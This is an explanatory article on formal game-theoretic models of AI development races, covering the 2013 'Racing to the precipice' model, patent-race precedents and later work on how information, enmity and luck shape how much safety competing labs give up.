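# Formal and strategic models of AI development races

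## What does a model of an AI race contain?

A race model is a formal model in which competitors choose how much safety to give up for a better chance of being first. The competitors are usually companies or states trying to build very advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Unsafe development may cause a catastrophe, a shared disaster that ends or ruins every competitor's payoffs. Race models belong to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2013, and researchers added at least half a dozen in 2026 alone.

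The concern behind these models can be stated without mathematics. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that careful development takes time because it requires testing, research and a willingness to delay a release. When the first company to finish earns the most, a company can get ahead by cutting this work, which gives the rivals it overtakes a reason to cut theirs. This can continue until winning is worth almost nothing to the winner. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think they avoid this problem because regulation, liability and customers penalize unsafe products. They concede that finishing first may not be the most profitable position in AI, since a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and enter a market it understands better.

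In 2026 the industry began to argue about this in public. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. On November 30, the head of Anthropic announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and within hours the head of its rival OpenAI called for limits on how smart AI may become relative to people (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

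### Two small games

The simplest model of a race has two labs, and each chooses to develop carefully or fast. That gives four outcomes, which each lab ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers give only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than the next.

Suppose each lab ranks the four outcomes this way, from best to worst: it goes fast while its rival is careful, both are careful, both go fast, and it is careful while its rival goes fast. This ranking defines the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor separately tempts two suspects to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. In each cell below, the first number is Lab A's ranking and the second is Lab B's.

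| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 from care and 4 from speed. If Lab B is fast, Lab A gets 1 from care and 2 from speed. Speed is better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for a player whatever the others do. Lab B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 2, although both would get 3 if both were careful.

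That result is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A lab that became careful by itself would drop from 2 to 1. Joint care is not an equilibrium, because either lab could abandon it and rise from 3 to 4. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for every player than another outcome. This can happen without malice or misunderstanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs.

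Each lab might instead prefer that both be careful over going fast against a careful rival, perhaps because it thinks even winning with an unsafe system is too dangerous to want. This swaps only the top two outcomes in each lab's ranking.

| Assurance game | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Lab A fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each lab now does best by matching the other's choice of care or speed, so neither choice is dominant. The game has two Nash equilibria, and both labs prefer the one in which both take care. Doubt about the other player can still lead to the worse one. Game theorists also call this game the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a hunter gets 4 from a shared stag, 3 from a hare and 0 from hunting stag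 alone. A hunter who thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner will stay expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, and so chooses the hare.

The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab gains by breaking a promise of restraint even when it is sure the other will keep it, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty. In an assurance game, good evidence that the rival is holding back can be enough. Public statements seldom reveal which game a speaker has in mind. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". A player in either game could give that answer, since players in both prefer joint care to a joint race. The games differ in whether the player would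 also pause once the others had stopped.

Both tables leave out everyone who is not playing. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person who makes it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm that they do not pay for. In a race model, the hazard externality is the part of the danger a racer creates that falls on others and that the racer therefore ignores. In Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), each of three identical labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Even the total across the three labs is an undercount, because it includes the labs' own stakes but not the public's losses, so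 a speed that suits the labs jointly could still be too fast for everybody else.

### The choices a modeller has to make

Published models of AI races contain more than a two-by-two payoff table. Each must specify who is racing, what the racers can do and see, what they stand to win, and how a catastrophe happens. Much of the disagreement between models comes from these choices.

Two is the most common number of players because it is the easiest to analyse. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the players are states, each of which races or pauses. Gan's model has three companies. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profit but suggest that their mathematics may also apply to the United States and China. In all these models, each company or government acts like one person with one set of aims, which is a large simplification.

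The available moves vary more. In *Racing to the precipice*, each team picks a safety level once, from 0 (no precaution) to 1 (full precaution). Gan's labs choose once what share of their computing power goes into making AI more capable. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* all advance at the same speed and decide only when to stop, and stopping is permanent. Two months later, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), let each firm set any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment and start again after a pause. Laboratory games tend to be simpler. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in each round. The race has a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

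A model can let racers move once or repeatedly. A racer that moves once cannot respond to anything, so threats, promises and reputations have no place in the model. One that moves repeatedly can hold back for as long as its rival does and speed up if the rival cheats, provided it can see what the rival is doing. *Racing to Ruin* first assumes that firms see immediately when a rival stops. It then adds a random delay before they find out, and later a suspicion that the rival may be irrational and never stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, racers cannot see the gap between what a rival company has built internally and what it has released. Both papers assume that racers know how dangerous the technology is, which real companies and governments do not.

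Many modellers assign rewards with a contest success function, a formula that turns the racers' efforts or arrival dates into their chances of winning. The function's decisiveness is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the extreme case, in which the winner gets everything. Gan uses a smoother formula, under which earlier arrival improves a lab's odds without guaranteeing that it wins. A model can also leave out the finishing line. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm earns a continuous profit of e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. A firm's profit rises as it advances and falls as its rival does, but if both advance equally, both earn more. A model may also include enmity, which measures how much worse a racer finds a rival's safe success than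 its own, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as catastrophe).

Models differ most substantively in how they treat catastrophe. Those that follow a race through time describe the danger with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time. In Gan's illustration, the hazard rate is 1% a month. After twelve months the total has reached 0.12, which makes the probability of catastrophe 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The source of the hazard determines what a pause can achieve. In *Racing to Ruin* the danger comes from pushing the technology further, so it ends when the firms stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it comes from capabilities that exceed a slowly rising safety threshold, so it continues through a pause until the threshold catches up. Gan's model has one hazard from training stronger models and another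 from having a model of a given strength in use, and safety research reduces both. If the hazard from use were the only one and its underlying rate were constant, slower development would raise the total risk in Gan's model, because the labs would spend longer in the dangerous period.

Models also differ in who suffers from a catastrophe. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, it wipes out every racer's payoff, whoever caused it. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, the risk is private, and a company that finishes behind never faces it and keeps what it has earned, however recklessly it played. A trailing company in this game risks only its own winnings, so its behaviour is weak evidence about a danger that everyone shares.

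*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues, however, that a shared danger can have no effect on a racer's decision to deploy. In outline, suppose the rival is about to deploy a system that carries an expected loss D for everyone. Going first yields the value of winning minus D, and going second yields the value of losing minus D. The difference is the same however large D is, so the racer deploys as if the danger did not exist. This holds only if the rival would have deployed anyway. If one racer's decision to stop leads the other to stop too, as it can in *Racing to Ruin*, D still affects the decision.

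### What the models inherited from patent races

Much of this modeling predates the worry about AI. Around 1980, economists began to model companies competing for a patent, where the first to make a discovery takes most or all of the reward. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), identical companies each pay a sum x at the start and receive a random completion date. Spending more raises h(x), the rate at which a company tends to make the discovery. A company's chance of winning is its own h(x) divided by the total for all companies, which is a contest success function. As more companies join, each spends less, but the discovery still comes sooner. Together they spend more than is good for them, because each company ignores how its own effort lowers the others' chances. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) likewise found that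 competition can push research past the speed that is best for society.

In Loury's race, no company can be ahead, because past work has no effect on its present chance of success. The competitors stay level until one of them wins. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) instead gives companies a stock of experience that builds up over time. If two companies cannot both make a profit and the laggard has no way to jump ahead, even an arbitrarily small head start makes the laggard give up. Competition becomes possible again if research has several stages, so that a laggard can reach the next one first, or if the leader learns of its rival's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg returned to delayed information in the two 2026 papers on AI, which he co-authored.

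Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added the pattern that people now tend to expect of any race, that the leader tries harder than the laggard and both try harder as the gap narrows. In a laboratory test, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders did not invest more than laggards who were close behind, and investment mostly did not follow the gap as predicted. These results are a reason for some caution about AI models that rely on similar reasoning about leads.

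AI race models keep the prize from patent race models and add a hazard from the research itself, which falls on every racer. In the patent models, a company can waste money on a race it loses, and society can pay for the same discovery several times, but the discovery harms no one. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate a firm's payoff by multiplying its profit π at each future date s by e^(−rs − Λ) and adding up the results. Here r is the discount rate, Λ is the hazard that has built up by date s, and e^(−Λ) is the chance that the industry still exists. Each of the two firms has its own π, but they share the same Λ, which grows as long as either of them keeps going. Patent theorists studied who would finish first and how soon, while including Λ let Fudenberg and Koh study how far the firms carry the technology before they stop.

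## What did the first formal model, "Racing to the precipice", find?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, models a race in which each team chooses its precautions once. The team with the best score builds the first AI, and that team's precautions alone determine the chance of a catastrophe. No hazard builds up over time, and the model is simple enough to solve with pen and paper. The report concludes that enmity and, in most cases, extra competitors make a catastrophe more likely. It also finds that teams that know more about their own and each other's abilities tend to run a more dangerous race, a result it calls surprising.

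### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is how quickly it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random and independent, and every value between 0 and μ is equally likely. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

The safety level is also the probability that the winner's AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.4, for example, a rival's success is still worth 0.6 to a team. This example comes from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which adds profit sharing to the model.

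The parameter μ determines how much a team's safety choices affect who wins, since dropping all precautions adds at most 1 point to its score. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than 3 on average, and recklessness rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.1, the teams are almost equally capable, and one that gives up a little safety can beat a more capable rival. A higher μ therefore describes a technology in which the outcome depends more on skill and less on willingness to take risks.

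Teams do not simply cut safety to zero, because the winner has to live with the result. A note in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that a team that spends nothing on safety is racing to win a world that will be worth nothing. It would often do better with a smaller chance of winning something valuable. The Nash equilibrium balances the chance of winning against the value of the prize, and it depends on what the teams know.

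### When nobody knows who is strong

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what money and staff they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

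Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which changes the outcome only if the team would otherwise have come second by less than ε. The probability of that is ε/μ, regardless of the number of teams. With more teams, a given team is less likely to come second, but the gap between first and second is more likely to be less than ε, and the two effects cancel out.

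Winning gives the team s on average, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × es/μ. The cut also has a cost, since the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its chance of success is now lower by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

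If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more and every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5. If both teams start at full safety, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Since a win is worth 1, this adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff, while the extra danger subtracts only half as much. Its rival has the same reason to cut. As both continue, a win becomes more likely to end in disaster, so each further cut gains less. At s = 0.5, the gain and loss from another such cut are both 0.005, so neither team cuts further. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both teams end up worse off than if they had cooperated, each with an expected payoff of 0.25 instead of the 0.5 they would have had with full precautions.

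### When each team knows only its own strength

Private information lets a team choose its safety level based on its capability (x in the formula). A strong team knows that it will probably win, so it can be careful. A weak team will win only if every other team is even weaker, so it has little to lose by taking risks.

A team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1), the chance that all the others are weaker. It again weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly more dangerous victory. There is one complication. If stronger teams are also more careful, their extra precautions use up part of their advantage and the scores bunch together, so a small cut in safety overtakes more rivals. The balance is now

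es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line, s = x/K, where K = e(n − 1) + 1. A team whose capability is K or more takes full precautions.

With two teams and full enmity, K is 2. A team with a capability of 1.5 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.75, and one with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1. If a team that chose 0.1 wins, a catastrophe is 90% likely.

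### When everybody can see who is ahead

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the second-strongest team to overtake it.

If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning this way gives it a payoff of at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It prefers to stay behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which is true when s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at exactly Δ/e, or chooses full safety if Δ is at least e.

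*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the laggard's choice of safety, which is (1 − e) times the leader's. Suppose enmity (e) is 1, the leader's capability is 1.5 and the laggard's is 1.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the laggard chooses 0, so both score 1.2. The leader wins by the smallest possible margin, with a 70% chance of catastrophe. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the laggard 0.3, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 40%.

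The same leader would have chosen 0.75 under private information. Seeing a strong rival just behind makes the leader much more reckless. If the laggard's capability had been 0.2, the leader would have seen that it was safe from a challenge and taken full precautions. Public information can therefore raise or lower the danger in a particular race, and the overall effect depends on how often the top two teams are close.

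### What the formulas give

The overall risk is the average over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/K | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ < K; otherwise K^n/((n + 1)μ^n) |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) |

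Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following risks. They show how strongly the results depend on each quantity, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for a real race.

| Teams | Enmity e | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
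| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The no-information column has the lowest figure in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a harm that comes from spreading true knowledge. A team has no special reason to gamble if it does not know whether it is weak, or to hurry if it cannot see a close rival. Such ignorance is hard to arrange, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what real states would know, since a state probably has some idea of how to build the technology it is working on.

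Private information is safer than public information in most rows, but with two teams and e = μ = 0.5 the risk is 78% under private information and 67% under public. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know is therefore too broad, as "Racing to the precipice" acknowledges in its main text. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that the comparison also depends on how much luck there is in the race.

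### Skill, enmity and the number of teams

A higher μ lowers the risk unless the risk is already zero, because cutting corners then does less to change who wins. When μ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for teams to take almost no precautions. As μ rises, the risk falls faster under private information than under public information. Under private information, a dangerous winner has to be weak, which requires all n teams to be weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^n. Under public information, the top two teams only have to be close, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams and full enmity, raising μ from 5 to 10 cuts the risk from 5.3% to 1.3% under private information, but only from 19% to 10% under public information.

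Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about μ, which they think depends mainly on the technology. They suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

"Racing to the precipice" is more hopeful about enmity, which teams could reduce by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects. Enmity multiplies what a team gains by winning, so lower enmity makes each cut in safety less attractive. With two teams and μ = 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 33% to 19% under private information and from 42% to 23% under public information.

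The formulas in "Racing to the precipice" show that low enmity does not always make a race safe. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and an enmity of only 0.1, the risk is 0% under no information and 19% under public information, but 70% under private information. The teams remain reckless even though they hardly mind losing. No team can solve this by being careful alone, because a team that would have won can add precautions only by risking defeat to a weaker team that takes even fewer. Under public information, the leader can take full precautions once its lead reaches the enmity e, which is easy when e is small. Under private information, a team needs a capability of at least K to do so, and K never falls below 1. This explains why openness can be safer among teams that are friendly but evenly matched.

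Under no information, extra teams raise the danger unless μ is so high that everyone still takes full precautions. Each team wins less often, so it less often suffers from its own recklessness, while the benefit of a small cut in safety stays the same. Under public information, extra teams narrow the average gap between the top two. With n teams the gap is μ/(n + 1), which falls from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five.

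Under private information, adding teams has two opposite effects. Each team becomes less careful, because K, the capability it needs to take full precautions, rises with the number of teams. But the best team is also likely to be more capable, and more capable teams are more careful. At an enmity of 0.5, K is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. If μ is 5, the chance that the best team falls short of K is 9% with two teams and 8% with five. When the best team does fall short, it tends to reach a larger share of K with five teams than with two, so it takes more precautions. The risk therefore drops from 3% to 1.3%.

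This is a weak argument for having more competitors. At the same enmity, the argument holds only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is already below 6%. At μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%. Armstrong and colleagues also raise a practical objection to splitting up an existing team, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

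### How much depends on the assumptions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) republished the model in the journal *AI and Society*. They added a sentence to the abstract that makes the model's usefulness depend on whether its results persist in more realistic models. A decade later, Gan cites it for the modest point that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. That point depends on few of the model's special assumptions, while the percentages and the ranking of the three information cases depend on most of them.

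The most restrictive assumption is that each team moves once. As Fudenberg and Koh observe, this means teams cannot watch their rivals or coordinate over time. In a longer race, the two teams in the example with μ = 1 might both keep their safety at 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the equilibrium through a series of small safety cuts, each made in response to the others. But teams that can respond to a rival's cuts can also respond to its restraint, so they might not end up at the one-move equilibrium. A team that moves once also cannot add precautions late in the race, when it may have learned that its system is more dangerous than it thought.

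The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a contest success function for two states, in which decisiveness can take any value. A lead of 0.1 in score gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 50. The 2013 rule is equivalent to infinite decisiveness. Lower decisiveness leaves more to luck, which would make cutting corners less rewarding. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, under no information and private information, risk always rises with decisiveness unless it is zero. The 2013 figures for two racers in those columns are therefore upper limits with respect to decisiveness.

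Another assumption of the 2013 model, that only the winner's safety affects the risk, works in the opposite direction. Real projects may run risky tests before anyone has won, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the overall danger. In their no-information case, this change makes the racers less careful, because part of the benefit of a racer's precautions now comes only when its rival wins, an outcome it values less. If both racers' precautions count equally, then with full enmity, μ = 1, and the 2013 rule for choosing the winner, each racer's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk of catastrophe rises from 50% to 75%.

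The model also assumes that each point of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one point. Miles Brundage questioned this in *Superintelligence 28*, arguing that customers might reward careful companies and that AI designed to work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was mainly useful for examining assumptions and prompting richer models.

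Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity but noted that it could differ between them. If it did, their reasoning for public information suggests that the e in Δ/e would be the second-placed team's enmity towards the leader, because that team's temptation to overtake limits how safe the leader can be. A leader with no enmity would still have to cut its precautions if the second-placed team was close behind and had high enmity towards it. Efforts to build trust would therefore do most good if they reduced the second-placed team's enmity towards the leader.

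"Racing to the precipice" also caps enmity at 1, which excludes teams that would rather see a catastrophe than a rival's success. With two teams and public information, removing the cap would not change the leader's safety, because a laggard with an enmity of 1 has already given up all its precautions. Under no information, removing the cap would make the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ = 1, for example, raising enmity from 1 to 2 would reduce each team's safety from 0.5 to 0.25.

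## Is a race safer when rivals can see each other's progress?

In the 2013 model, where the highest score always won, revealing everyone's capabilities usually made the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer when luck has enough influence on who wins, though a problem in one of their formulas weakens this conclusion.

### A race with luck in it

The race is between two states and keeps the 2013 model's capabilities, enmity and one-for-one safety-performance tradeoff. The new element is the contest success function. A state whose performance (its capability minus its safety level) exceeds its rival's by d wins with probability

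1/(1 + exp(−md))

where m is decisiveness, which is infinite in the 2013 model. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas for one that works, and high when a technology improves on an existing one.

Decisiveness may also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American government could forecast how long a bomb would take, and its scientists had become secretive. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the secrecy as a response to higher decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then.

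Suppose both states know each other's capabilities and enmity is full. If a state with a win probability of p raises its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, it gains pε because its victories are safer. It loses s × mp(1 − p)ε because it wins less often. In equilibrium these are equal, so

s = 1/(m(1 − p))

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity e is below 1, the left side becomes s − (1 − e)s′, where s′ is the rival's safety level. Two tied states each win half the time, so both choose 2/(em). The table shows what these conditions give at full enmity.

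| Gap in capability | Leader's safety (m = 6) | Laggard's safety (m = 6) | Risk of catastrophe (m = 6) | Risk if the better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 19% | 0% |

As in the 2013 model, disclosure makes the race safer if the states are far apart and more dangerous if they are close. Luck weakens both effects. A close race becomes less dangerous because cutting corners does less to improve a state's chance of winning, and a lopsided race becomes more dangerous because a state that is behind and cutting corners sometimes wins.

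### Historical examples

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with four historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly revealed itself as a close rival when it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not prioritised speed in the American satellite programme before the launch, but he did afterwards, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race.

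Secrecy can be more dangerous than openness when one rival is far ahead. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built missiles quickly in response. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers and chose not to race.

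The examples fit the model only loosely. They show whether states sped up, but not whether they gave up precautions. In the missile case, a mistaken estimate also cannot explain why the United States kept building after it learned of the mistake, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

### Public or private information?

To compare the information cases, Emery-Xu and colleagues average the risk over all the capabilities that the two states might have. Let F(x) be the chance that a state with capability x beats a randomly chosen rival if both take the same precautions. When neither state knows any capability, including its own, both choose

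s = μ/(2e[F(μ) − F(0)])

up to a maximum of 1. The term in square brackets is the difference between the strongest and weakest states' chances of winning. It approaches 1 as m grows, which gives the 2013 result for two teams, μ/(2e). When each state knows only its own capability x, the published formula is

s(x) = ∫ F(c)^e dc / F(x)^e

where the integral runs over every c up to x, and s again cannot exceed 1.

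In the main simulation, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the switch to how quickly states restore their precautions as luck becomes more important. Under public information, most of the danger comes from nearly tied states, which restore their precautions quickly because their odds are the most sensitive to a small cut in safety. Under private information, a state does not know whether its rival is close, and it restores its precautions more slowly.

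However, the private-information formula does not match the contest. If μ is close to 0, both states have the same capability and there is nothing to hide, so all three information cases should give the same answer. With full enmity and m = 4, the conditions for no information and public information both give a safety level of 0.5, but the private-information formula gives 0.35. This is because F compares the states' capabilities, while the contest compares their performance, which their precautions reduce.

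The next table compares the published formula with an approximate numerical solution in which the odds depend on performance, as the contest rule requires. It uses the simulation's values of e and μ.

| Decisiveness m | No information | Private (published formula) | Private (contest rule) | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 35% | 44% |
| Infinite | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

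With the corrected figures, public information is no longer safer at m = 3, so luck does not make openness the better choice for these bitter rivals, and the threshold of 6 should not guide policy. In every row, states are still safest when they know nothing.

There is still a case in which public information is safer, and it was already present in the 2013 model. When the better performer always wins and enmity is no higher than about 0.62, two racers are safer under public information if

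μ < ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

At an enmity of 0.5, this means a μ below 1.67, and at an enmity of 0.9, a μ below about 1.44. At full enmity, public information is never safer. Openness therefore helps most when enmity is moderate and corner-cutting has a large effect on who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues print the condition with a cube in place of the first square. That would make public information safer at an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, but the 2013 formulas give a risk there of 23% under public information and 19% under private.

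### When racers are wrong about each other

All these results assume that any beliefs racers hold about their rivals are correct. In the 2013 model with full enmity, a leader with a capability of 1.5 takes full precautions if it knows that its rival's capability is only 0.2. If it wrongly believes that the rival's capability is 1.2, it accepts a 70% chance of catastrophe.

A larger mistake can be worse. If the same leader believes its rival has 2.5, it thinks it is behind and drops all its precautions. It then wins with a system that is certain to fail.

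The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is the standard example of an overestimated rival. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also note Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war, so correct information might not have been enough to slow it down.

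A laggard that learns its true position may give up, as in some patent races, where continuing costs money it is unlikely to recover. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, racing costs nothing and no state can leave, so a laggard can only change its precautions, and how it changes them depends on its enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and m = 10, a state chooses a safety level of 0.4 when it is tied and about 0.6 when it is hopelessly behind, because it would rather accept its rival's success than risk a catastrophe. With full enmity, it becomes more reckless as it falls behind (see the first table). Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly contrast Argentina and Brazil, which stayed out of the nuclear race, with North Korea, whose enmity was high enough for it to start a weapons programme from far behind.

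### Seeing progress and sharing it

Openness can also change how far apart the racers are. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is mainly about developers that publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier. In a race model, publishing this work makes close races more common, while disclosing capabilities only lets racers know whether their race is close.

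Bostrom argues that a close race makes it hard for developers to pause for safety work or to accept a safer system that performs worse. Suppose the last part of a safety system takes six months and can be built only after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a one-year lead could do this work and still be ahead, but one with a one-month lead would be overtaken by a less careful rival. Similarly, if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, only a developer with a large lead can use it without falling behind. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

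The main argument for openness is that no small group could dominate if everyone had AI. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, used this argument to defend its original policy of openness. Bostrom agrees that openness makes such a monopoly less likely. But he doubts that having many AI systems would keep any one of them under control, since developers who copy the same code may also copy the same flaw. He is more favourable to openness about safety techniques and goals, and to letting outsiders supervise a project's plans. These forms of openness do less to help a trailing developer catch up.

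### What AI companies can see

In 2017, Bostrom described most leading AI developers as highly open. By contrast, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first and might never release some of them to the public. A company gains an advantage by using its best model to speed up its own research, and releasing the model would give away part of that advantage. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release.

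By 2026, there was direct evidence of a gap between internal and public models. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's coding product Codex, who called the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and said it had let his team bring some plans forward by about six months. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Fudenberg and Koh also cite a 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR as evidence of the gap.

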